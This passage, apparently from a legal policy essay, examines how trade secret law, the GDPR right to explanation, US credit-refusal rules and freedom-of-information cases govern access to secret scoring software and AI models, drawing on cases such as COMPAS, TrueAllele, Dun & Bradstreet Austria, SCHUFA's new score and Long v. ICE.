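Northpointe had argued that Rudin was "as threatening as any direct competitor". In one sense this was reasonable, since the company loses as much when a state abandons COMPAS after reading her criticism as when a state switches to a rival. But a competitor who copies the formula gains from Northpointe's work without paying for it, while a critic who shows that the formula misjudges young offenders gains nothing from using it. Northpointe loses sales to the critic because its customers have learned something true about the product. If trade secret law also shielded owners from criticism, the owners of the worst products would benefit most. The American definition bases a secret's value on what others could gain from it, so it covers losses from copying much more naturally than losses from criticism.

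A court may keep a company's confidential material from an expert who is not a competitor but whose work opposes the company's products. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), artists suing the makers of AI image generators wanted their expert, Ben Zhao, to see the companies' confidential material. Zhao is an academic who has released tools meant to disrupt such products. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld a magistrate judge's order denying Zhao access, though Zhao could still testify. Orrick accepted that Zhao was not an "actual competitor" and that no earlier case addressed the exact issue, but he agreed that Zhao's work put him in an "adversarial posture" towards the companies' products.

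The rulings are compatible if Rudin posed a threat to Northpointe's reputation, while Zhao posed a threat to the functioning of the companies' products. Neither ruling binds other courts, but applying the California reasoning to large neural networks could exclude many of the people best able to examine a model, because researchers who study how models fail often build the attacks that expose the failures. A court could instead tighten the conditions of access, as Judge McCarthy did.

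### Secret software in criminal cases

Some American states recognise a trade secret privilege, which lets the holder withhold evidence altogether rather than show it to the other side's experts under a protective order. In 2015 a California appeals court applied this privilege against Martell Chubbs, a murder defendant who wanted the source code of TrueAllele. The program, made by Cybergenetics, calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person.

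The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise this privilege in criminal cases. She reasoned as follows:

1. A defendant must already show that evidence is relevant before a court will order anyone to produce it, so people cannot demand source code out of curiosity.
2. If the evidence is relevant and sensitive, a protective order can restrict who sees it and what they do with it.
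3. A privilege therefore changes the outcome mainly when a defendant needs the evidence and a court could have protected it anyway.
4. Defendants are rarely in a position to compete with the company, so the danger that trade secret law exists to prevent is smaller than in a business lawsuit.

Wexler added that withholding evidence on this ground treats a criminal trial like a competition between businesses, and implies that the state values a company's property above a defendant's liberty.

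Trade secrets can leak despite a protective order, and software used in hundreds of prosecutions might be seen by dozens of defence experts, each of whom adds to the risk. But companies accept a similar risk when they sue each other, and there the other side may be an actual competitor. Some vendors might stop selling to crime laboratories if they had to reveal their code, but a government can make access a condition of the contract and buy from a company that accepts it.

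Cybergenetics itself makes a more substantial argument, that nobody needs the code to judge TrueAllele because laboratories can run the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors they know and count its mistakes. Such studies are good evidence of how the program usually performs, but weaker evidence of how it performs on an unusual sample, and they may not reveal departures from its published method.

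*State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, tested whether a protective order adequately addresses trade secret concerns. Cybergenetics had offered to let Corey Pickett's defense expert read the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if proprietary material leaked. The company's founder estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. In February 2021 an appeals court ordered fuller access under a protective order. It told judges to consider whether expert testimony supports the request for access, how specific the request is, and what safeguards are available for the company's property.

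In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court also ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code to the defence. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) reports that the court did not let the company's trade secret override the defendant's rights. A defence team bound to confidentiality can examine the code while it stays secret from everyone else, including competitors, so the ruling does not require the paper's broader conclusion that transparency takes priority over secrecy.

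Letting an expert examine a system under a protective order can work well for finding a mistake in one person's case. Lu describes Glenn Rodríguez, whom New York's parole board turned down after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS assessment. He could not prove that the error affected his score. An expert with that access could have recalculated the score using the correct information.

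A protective order works badly when the fault it conceals affects many people. In a 2016 federal case, a defence expert examined a DNA program written by New York City's crime laboratory and found an undisclosed function that dropped some data from the calculation. The protective order kept him from warning defendants in other cases until October 2017, when the judge lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. By then the laboratory had used the program in more than a thousand cases. A court could prevent this by requiring experts to report serious errors to a regulator or to other defendants' lawyers, while keeping the code confidential.

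These DNA programs consist mostly of rules that people wrote, so an expert can find errors by reading them. An equivalent order for a neural network would have to cover the weights and a way to run them.

### When a government orders publication

A legislature can go further than a court and require owners to publish their trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given regulators its pesticide research so that it could sell the pesticides. It objected to a law that let the regulators use the data to assess other companies' products and release some of it to the public.

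The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the government might disclose its data but submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell, so the company could not reasonably expect secrecy. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

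Courts usually assess such claims by weighing the economic harm to the owner, the character and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that none of these factors favored drug companies challenging an Oregon price-reporting law, which lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. One of the questions in the case is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views (Scherer 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

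Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and any cleaning or processing. The law covers systems released since 2022 and does not exempt trade secrets. It does not require developers to explain how a model reaches a particular answer.

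xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague. It posted a limited summary the next day. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

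Hattingh explains why a summary may leave out the valuable part of a trade secret. If xAI has invented a better rule for filtering data, it can state that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Hattingh knows of no company that has persuaded a court that forced disclosure of a trade secret is an outright seizure, and considers xAI's argument under the ordinary balancing test more orthodox. California can reply that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there, as Monsanto did after 1978. This reply is weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

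xAI's best argument about secrecy is that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. This could be true of an unusual source. But xAI would have to identify the source to the court, which it could ask to do under seal, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries.

The free speech claim has come closer to success, with Judge Bernal seeing a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win on it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later. The duty to publish remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech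 could also threaten laws that exempt trade secrets, because a company can object to compelled speech even when the information is not secret.

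## The right to an explanation in European law and in credit scoring

European data protection law, unlike American due process, binds companies as well as public bodies. It lets a person ask the company that scored her to explain the result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has agreed, she can demand that a human step in and can contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if she asks for it.

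The regulation does not specify how much information is enough. The leading ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

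CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, also showed that she had very good credit, although she had been denied the contract because of an assessment that found the opposite.

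An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the ruling became final, but the company still told CK nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had done enough. She took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other cases.

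The Vienna court then asked the EU court whether CK was entitled to all this. It worried that a company could give false explanations if nobody could check them.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A general account of how credit scoring works would not meet that standard, nor would an accurate description of a different calculation. Therefore, if the Vienna court confirmed that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent her differed from the one used to refuse her the contract, the company had to explain why.

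A company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The invented lender's formula, with its four numbers, might still pass, since an applicant could work through it by hand. A file of a neural network's weights would fail. A company that uses a neural network would still have to explain its decisions, because the court held that complex processing does not remove the duty.

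The court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and it quoted official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. But it did not hold that a company may always withhold the formula. So a person may sometimes need the weights as well as a plain explanation, and national courts have to decide when.

The court also suggested that in a case like CK's, the Vienna court might accept as sufficient a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, like the invented lender's statement about one fewer missed payment. An owner can produce such statements just as well for a neural network by running the model again with altered inputs, though a large collection of them may help someone rebuild the model.

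Yet CK has no way to check a statement of this kind. The expert's list would have let her redo the calculation, but the EU court did not say she was entitled to the list. It pointed out that she has a separate right to see her data and make sure they are correct, but the Arkansas and Idaho benefit cases showed that a calculation can be wrong even when the data are correct.

CK's case also shows that decision logic can be split between two companies. Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had calculated the score, but the phone operator decided what score was good enough. If the invented lender had bought its score from an agency, the agency could have explained the score of 24, but only the lender could have explained the cutoff of 30. A person who receives a good explanation from only one of the companies may still not know why she was refused.

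### Weighing a trade secret in private

The CJEU ruled that a company that withholds information as secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This in camera review can end in full disclosure, partial disclosure or a less revealing form of explanation, but the person must receive some information.

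Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business secret. The court held that EU law rules out such a provision, because the balance has to be struck case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance. The same reasoning would seem to count against a national law that always put transparency first.

The procedure protects secrets well, since the GDPR binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. It is less effective at finding errors. In the New York parole case, the prisoners' own expert examined COMPAS and had a strong reason to look for faults. An authority has less reason to look and may lack the skills. The Vienna court needed an outside expert just to decide which information mattered.

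### Who can use the right

The case went back to the court in Vienna, which had to decide what CK should receive. The ruling soon had effects elsewhere in Austria. In March 2025, the data protection authority told the trade body for financial service providers that general descriptions will probably not be enough and that an explanation has to fit the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a ruling against a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. The court found that the agency did make them, because other companies relied heavily on its scores. It also rejected the agency's trade secret claim as too unspecific, much the same reason that xAI's claim failed in California.

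In another Austrian case, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the authority found that a credit agency had violated a man's rights merely by calculating and passing on a score called the RiskIndicator. The agency had not told him that it made automated decisions or how they worked. The authority gave the agency four weeks to supply the information.

A credit bureau's duty to explain its scores depends on a December 2023 EU court ruling about the German bureau SCHUFA. Bureaus had argued that they made no decisions, because they only produced scores and somebody else refused the loan. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, only the lender would have had to explain the decision, and it doesn't have the bureau's formula.

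The condition has turned out to be a serious obstacle. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided a case in June 2026 about a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such companies can automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic to him because the score could have had that effect. The higher court overturned the order because a possibility of harm was not enough, and nobody had established whether the company had made any decision about him or how that decision had affected him.

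Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires an actual decision but makes it easier to prove. In 2023, SCHUFA sent four people their scores, rating levels and the types of data it used. A court in Dresden ordered it to tell them more, but the Federal Court of Justice overturned the orders on 21 October 2026 and sent all four cases back. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the claimants must show that a score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences. If they show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company that turned them down soon afterwards, a court will initially presume that the score was the reason. The judges added that the information SCHUFA sent in 2023 is not enough wherever the right to an explanation applies.

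They did not decide how detailed an explanation has to be. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, a regional court in Bayreuth had held in April 2025 that a credit agency must explain which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no defence. Under that reading, a person would receive something close to the part of the formula that applies to her. The Dresden court may have to choose between this standard and one closer to a list of factors.

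Either way, the right applies only after a refusal. Someone who wants to understand her score before she applies for a mortgage can't use it, but she can still ask to see the data themselves.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in a package that would also change other digital laws. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025) lists a new definition of personal data among the main changes. A narrower definition could limit the right to an explanation, which covers only the processing of personal data. Courts are still interpreting the existing right, as the German judgment of October 2026 shows.

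### The American refusal letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. She does not have to prove that a score was decisive or that a machine made the decision. The lender must name the principal reasons, and can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. European law may well also require an account of how each factor counted.

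Lenders that use scores generate these reasons automatically. The software attaches a short code to each factor, picks the factors that hurt the applicant most, and prints the sentence for each code. The hard part is deciding what "hurt the most" means. The official commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender may pick the factors where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to the invented lender, with invented averages.

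| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −24 | −16 | −8 |
| Years at address | +6 | +4 | +10 |
| Age of account | +2 | +3 | +4 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 8 points short on missed payments and 1 point short on the age of her account, but 2 points ahead on length of residence, so her letter would give two reasons. Compared with all applicants, she is 16 points short on missed payments, 4 on length of residence and 2 on the age of her account, so her letter would give three reasons, with length of residence second. Both letters would be lawful and would describe the same formula correctly. An applicant who received the second letter might put off moving house, although she already does better on length of residence than many people the lender approves.

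A lender that uses a neural network has no column of points to compare, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, her other debts and hundreds of other inputs. The lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed to the decision with a feature attribution method, and different methods can rank the factors differently.

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the duty to give specific reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, and that they may not use a model so opaque that they can't identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, in September 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest entry on the bureau's sample checklist when the real reason was something else. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without making a new rule. The duty itself would remain because it is in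 the statute and the regulation, but lenders would have less notice of how the bureau interprets it.

The American rule covers more people because it applies to refusals by humans as well as machines, and it does not depend on a lawsuit over whether the lender relied on an automated score. The European right can require more detail about how the score was calculated. Neither entitles an applicant to the whole formula, though SCHUFA, which spent years defending the secrecy of its formula, has since gone some way towards disclosing it voluntarily.

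### From a secret formula to twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Landlords, banks and phone companies use its reports. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice let it keep its method secret under the data protection act then in force. According to Blasek (2025), the protection covered the formula, the general quantities that went into it, the weight of each element and the way SCHUFA formed its comparison groups. The judges believed that the legislature had meant trade secrecy to prevail over transparency. A rule that trade secrecy always prevails is hard to reconcile with the later ruling on CK's phone contract.

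In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. It says that consumers and companies now see the same score, and that the old scores dated from 2016, before small loans and comparison websites became so common.

The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long she has lived at her address. SCHUFA's account does not include the number of points each possible answer earns, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman's twelve entries add up to 720 points, 80 of them from a credit card she has held for twelve years. If she cancels it, and her next oldest card is a year old and earns 30 points, her score falls by 50 to 670, provided nothing else changes. Because the points are added together,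 she can work this out without knowing anything about the other eleven criteria.

To do it in advance, however, she needs to know that a one-year-old card earns 30 points. A statement of her own twelve entries lets her check the addition and see where she loses points. Only the full point table lets her predict the effect of a change or compare herself with someone else. The statement and the table are different levels of disclosure, though either could fit the description of a score that consumers can add up themselves.

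She may also add everything up correctly and still not know why a bank refused her. In September 2026 dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) covered reports by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that accused SCHUFA of a lack of transparency. SCHUFA rejects the criticism. Rhein-Zeitung's article of the same title (2026) explains that companies can obtain additional credit data from SCHUFA on request. If a bank used such data, which falls outside the twelve criteria, the public score would explain only part of its decision.

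SCHUFA no longer decides entirely for itself what to disclose. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2026, is the country's first comprehensive statute on scoring, with rules on transparency and on which data a score may use. Since 20 November, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026), SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. This duty resembles the American duty to name principal reasons, and is much narrower than a duty to publish a point table.

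The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected in February to the limits on data. It argued that scores will get worse if the law excludes information that helps predict repayment and nothing else can make up for the loss. That is true, but the loss has to be measured for each type of data. The argument also concerns what a score may contain, and is not a reason to keep the contents secret.

### What the complaints show

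*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published on 18 June by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that reached local advice centres between March and May 2026. Many of the people quoted saw their rating fall when the new score replaced the old one, though their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts scored 695. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the ordinary facts of being young as risks. Others lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank, and some felt they now had to plan such choices around the score.

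Several people complained that they could not find out why their rating had changed. Anyone can add up the new score from its twelve entries, but a person would also need the old formula to understand why their rating fell. SCHUFA could help by running the same person's data through both versions, as the Idaho agency could have done. SCHUFA warns people that the two scales are not directly comparable, so a fall from "excellent" to "good" may reflect the new labels as much as a changed assessment of the person.

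Other complaints concern the data. One man wanted to correct the date from which SCHUFA counted his time at his address. He reports that SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate, and did not tell him where the wrong date came from. He knew which entry was wrong because the criteria were published, but he still did not get it corrected.

Advisers at the centres wrote up cases they found unusual, and vzbv looked for common themes in these accounts. The federation acknowledges in a footnote that the cases cannot show how often such problems occur, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People whose rating rose had little reason to visit an advice centre. The complaints also cannot establish that the score is inaccurate. The man with €300,000 may well be a safe borrower, but testing whether people with 695 points repay less often than people with 800 would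 require following thousands of people in each group. vzbv's method does not support its conclusion that the cases reveal structural defects in the score's fairness. Its evidence is better on clarity, because a person's report that an explanation confused her is direct evidence about the explanation.

### Could a simple public model replace a secret one?

Cynthia Rudin, the expert whom Northpointe tried to keep away from COMPAS, believes that the dispute over explaining secret models is largely unnecessary. She set out the argument in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. It runs roughly as follows:

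1. For many important decisions the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age, debts or past convictions.
2. On such data, many different models predict about equally well, because much of what determines the outcome is not in the data at all.
3. Among so many good models there is probably a simple one that people can read in full.
4. If there is, a complex or secret model offers no gain in accuracy to set against the harm it does to people who can't check it.

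The third step is a conjecture about any given task, so somebody has to look for the simple model. Researchers have found one for predicting crime. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model for Broward County, Florida, that consists of three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of past convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better.

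This is strong evidence that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate in that county. It is a weaker argument for simple models, because they were all wrong about a third of the time. A public score with the same accuracy would be easier to contest, but a judge would still have good reason not to rely on it.

The evidence in credit is more mixed. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition to find ways of explaining complex models of home-equity loans. Rudin's team instead built a readable model that predicted about as well as the complex ones. But when Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data in 2015, several complex methods beat logistic regression, the standard technique behind simple scores. The gains were modest, but even a modest gain can be worth a lot to a lender. If a better model prevented two extra defaults in every thousand loans,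 a bank with a million loans of €10,000 would avoid 2,000 defaults and up to €20 million in losses. The better model would also benefit some people whom the simpler score would have wrongly refused.

SCHUFA's new score tests a different part of the argument, whether such a model is commercially viable. After years of insisting that its method had to stay secret, SCHUFA now provides banks, phone companies and online shops with a score that is the sum of twelve numbers. It can probably do this because its data is its most valuable asset. A rival that copied the point table would still lack records on 68 million people. Northpointe is in a weaker position, since a corrections department can fill in a questionnaire itself and would need only the formula. SCHUFA's example should therefore apply to other companies that hold data nobody else has, but not necessarily to those that sell only a method.

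SCHUFA has not supplied any accuracy figures in its account of the new score. It could score the same group of people by both the old and new methods, wait a year or two, and publish how well each predicted who would fail to pay. If the new score did as well, the old secrecy would have protected nothing that borrowers or lenders needed. If it did worse, the difference would show how much accuracy is lost by using a score that people can read, and legislators could decide whether that loss was acceptable. Rudin has proposed a similar rule that any organisation wanting to use an opaque model in a high-stakes decision should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

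Rudin's argument is weakest where individual inputs mean nothing on their own, as in images, sound and free text. A point table for X-rays would have to award points for the brightness of single pixels, and no single pixel shows a tumour. Her group has built image-recognition networks that justify an answer by showing similar parts of known images, but these networks still contain many learned weights. Nobody has a simple model that can hold a conversation or write a program, so developers of large language models have nothing to publish in place of the weights.

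Many decisions that involve such a model could still use a simple one for the final step. A lender might use a neural network to extract an applicant's income, rent and any missed payments from her bank statements, then put those three facts into a published scoring formula. The network's mistakes would then appear as wrong facts about her, which she could see and correct without knowing how the network had read the statements. This works only if the lender uses nothing else from the network in the decision. If the lender also included the network's overall rating of the applicant, nobody could check the score by adding it up.

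## Public records requests for algorithms

Public records laws let anyone request government documents, usually without giving a reason, whereas a right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a system's decision. The government therefore has to assume that whatever it releases will reach competitors and people who want to game the system, as well as journalists.

The main American public records law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), covers federal agencies, and states have their own laws for state and local bodies. Under FOIA, an agency must release any record a person asks for unless one of nine exemptions applies, and in court the agency has to prove that one does. Courts in Washington, D.C., have treated computer program files as records. But an agency can only release what it has. A request for the code behind Houston's teacher ratings would have produced nothing, because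 SAS never gave the code to the school district.

### The rules that decide these cases

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. It can protect a vendor's formula, but not one that the agency's own staff wrote.

Courts used to ask whether releasing a company's information would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper sought each store's food stamp revenue. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A vendor could meet this test by showing that it has never published its weights and that the agency assured it of secrecy, without showing that a rival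 could profit from them.

Congress made harm relevant again in a 2016 amendment. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. The amendment applies only to requests made after June 2016, so it did not help the requesters in the two main federal cases below, who applied in 2010 and 2015.

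Exemption 7(E) protects the government's own methods. It covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement purposes if their release would disclose techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also covers such records if their release would disclose guidelines for investigations or prosecutions, but only "if such disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

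Courts disagree about whether the condition at the end applies to techniques and procedures or only to guidelines. If it applies only to guidelines, an agency that shows its software is an investigative technique can withhold it without showing that release would help anyone break the law. The federal appeals court in New York adopted that reading in 2010. The federal appeals court in Washington has looked for a risk with techniques and procedures as well as guidelines, but the agency need only explain logically how release might create one. That court once said that even "the chance of a reasonably expected risk" would be enough. Once an agency has met this standard, the judge does not weigh the risk against what the public would gain from the record.

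The last rule is segregability, the duty to release the parts of a record that can reasonably be separated from the exempt parts. If the rule works as intended, an agency could black out the lines of a program that check passwords and release the lines that compute a score.

### The code behind background checks

In April 2015 Ronald Sheridan asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for the source code of e-QIP, the website where applicants for federal jobs entered their histories for background investigations. OPM was then carrying out more than two million of these investigations a year. The agency did not answer, and he sued without a lawyer. In *Sheridan v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2017), Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let OPM withhold everything: 3,241 files of code, a 79-page design manual and a 109-page operations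 manual.

OPM feared that applicants would use the code to cheat. Sheridan replied that e-QIP only collected answers to forms that anyone could already read. But an OPM official had sworn that the code also shows which answers trigger further investigation and which fields the agency compares to find inconsistencies. Jackson accepted the official's account because nothing in the record contradicted it. If it is true, OPM had a good reason to withhold those parts of the code, since an applicant who knew the system compares two dates could make two false dates match.

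OPM also feared that releasing the code would help hackers. Sheridan submitted a statement from a NASA security specialist, who thought the release would make no significant difference because attackers already have tools for finding flaws. Hackers had previously broken into OPM's systems without the source code. Jackson called these arguments "entirely rational" but rejected them because the exemption requires only a logical risk, not a substantial increase in danger.

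Sheridan's best argument was that OPM could segregate the harmless code and release it. Programmers divide code into functions that each perform one task, so some of the 3,241 files were probably harmless. OPM's official swore, in general terms, that the harmless and exempt portions were inextricably intertwined. Its lawyer added that even innocuous screens would help a scammer build a convincing imitation of e-QIP. Jackson found this sufficient, relying partly on a legal presumption that agencies release what they can. The scammer argument is weak because it would apply to almost any government website, and a scammer could copy many of the screens from a browser. It also doesn't justify withholding code that never produces a screen.

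### A museum map for thieves

A second case in the same court had a different outcome, though the initial arguments were similar. In October 2010 Susan Long and David Burnham of Syracuse University, who gathered data on government enforcement, asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for documentation of two databases. One holds the main records on people whom immigration officers investigate, arrest, detain or deport, and the other holds a subset of that data for reports and statistics.

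The two researchers wanted the names of the databases' tables (similar to spreadsheets) and fields (the tables' columns), the meanings of the codes, and the schemas, which lay out how the tables connect. A list of fields shows what officials record about each person, much as a list of inputs shows what a score takes into account, though none of this information is a decision rule.

In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020), ICE argued that the documentation would help a hacker who had already broken in. Such a hacker might trick the program into running database commands typed into a web page's search box. With the schema, the hacker could build a copy of the database to rehearse on, then find valuable records quickly and hide the evidence. Judge Amit Mehta compared the schema to a map of a museum's vaults in the hands of art thieves. The map would not help them pick the locks,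 but it would help them avoid the motion sensors and leave sooner once they were inside.

The researchers' security expert conceded that the schema would save a hacker some time, though only "a couple queries". Mehta held that this was enough because the data was so sensitive and the exemption requires so little. The expert had not addressed ICE's point about hiding the evidence.

Mehta therefore let ICE keep the schemas secret but ordered it to review the table names, field names and codes for anything it could safely release. At a two-day hearing, ICE's witness, Tadgh Smith, had admitted that many of these were harmless. Releasing the field name "AD", for instance, would be safe because anyone could guess it stands for "address". The sensitive names were those that showed which tables connect to each other.

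Smith also invoked "defense in depth", protecting a system with many layers of security, and said that every detail released creates a threat. Mehta rejected this as a reason to withhold everything, writing that "virtually limitless non-disclosure is incompatible with FOIA". Sheridan might have benefited from a similar hearing, because his case was decided by Jackson on written statements and oral argument, and nobody could ask OPM's official which of the 3,241 files were dangerous.

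ICE then went through the material line by line, released some and blacked out the rest. Mehta ruled on the remaining dispute in *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), more than fifteen years after the original requests. Much of it concerned keys, the fields that link one table to another. ICE's "Attorney" table gives each lawyer an ID, and its "Case" table uses that ID to record who is handling each case. A hacker who knows this can trace a case to its lawyer's name and firm.

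The researchers agreed that ICE could withhold the coded names of these linking fields. Mehta also let ICE withhold the fields' definitions, because Smith had explained that they describe where the data comes from. But he ordered ICE to release the plain-English names, such as "Attorney ID" for "CSE_Aty_ID". Smith had testified earlier that ICE gives out plain-English names to reduce the danger, and in 2023 the agency had sent the researchers a spreadsheet that seemed to contain some of these names. ICE would neither confirm nor deny the match.

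Some of the other redactions were hard to defend. ICE appeared to have blacked out the web addresses of federal courts, the initials of an agency that no longer exists, and the names and descriptions of fields in a table that records when former field office directors served. Mehta ordered ICE to release anything unrelated to active databases or continuing operations. It could still withhold details of how its databases connect to other active ones, such as a fingerprint database, even if the public knows the other database exists.

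Where Mehta drew these lines depended heavily on how well ICE explained itself. ICE could have shown him the sensitive evidence in camera but chose not to, and it lost on several points where it offered only general statements. Some of the material he ordered released may carry a risk that ICE failed to describe. The case is therefore good evidence that agencies withhold more than they need to, but weaker evidence about which database details are safe to release.

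### Exempting a whole category

Legislators sometimes settle the matter in advance. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a formula called the discriminant function, or DIF, to help choose which tax returns to audit. A high score means that an audit is likely to change the tax owed. The IRS derives the formula's weights from the results of past audits, which makes DIF much closer to a learned model than e-QIP is.

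Susan Long had also sued the IRS with Philip Long in the 1970s for data from its audit research, and they won an appeal in 1979. In 1981, Congress provided that no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data it uses to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Those standards and data correspond to the invented lender's weights and training data. In *Gillin v. IRS* (1992), a federal appeals court also let the agency withhold DIF scores under Exemption 7(E).

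The case for secrecy is stronger here than in the database dispute. A taxpayer who knew the weights could move deductions from one line to another until the score fell, while still underpaying. But the law leaves it largely to the Treasury, which also runs the audits, to decide whether disclosure would cause harm. An outsider who suspects that DIF unfairly singles out one group of taxpayers can't use a records request to check the formula.

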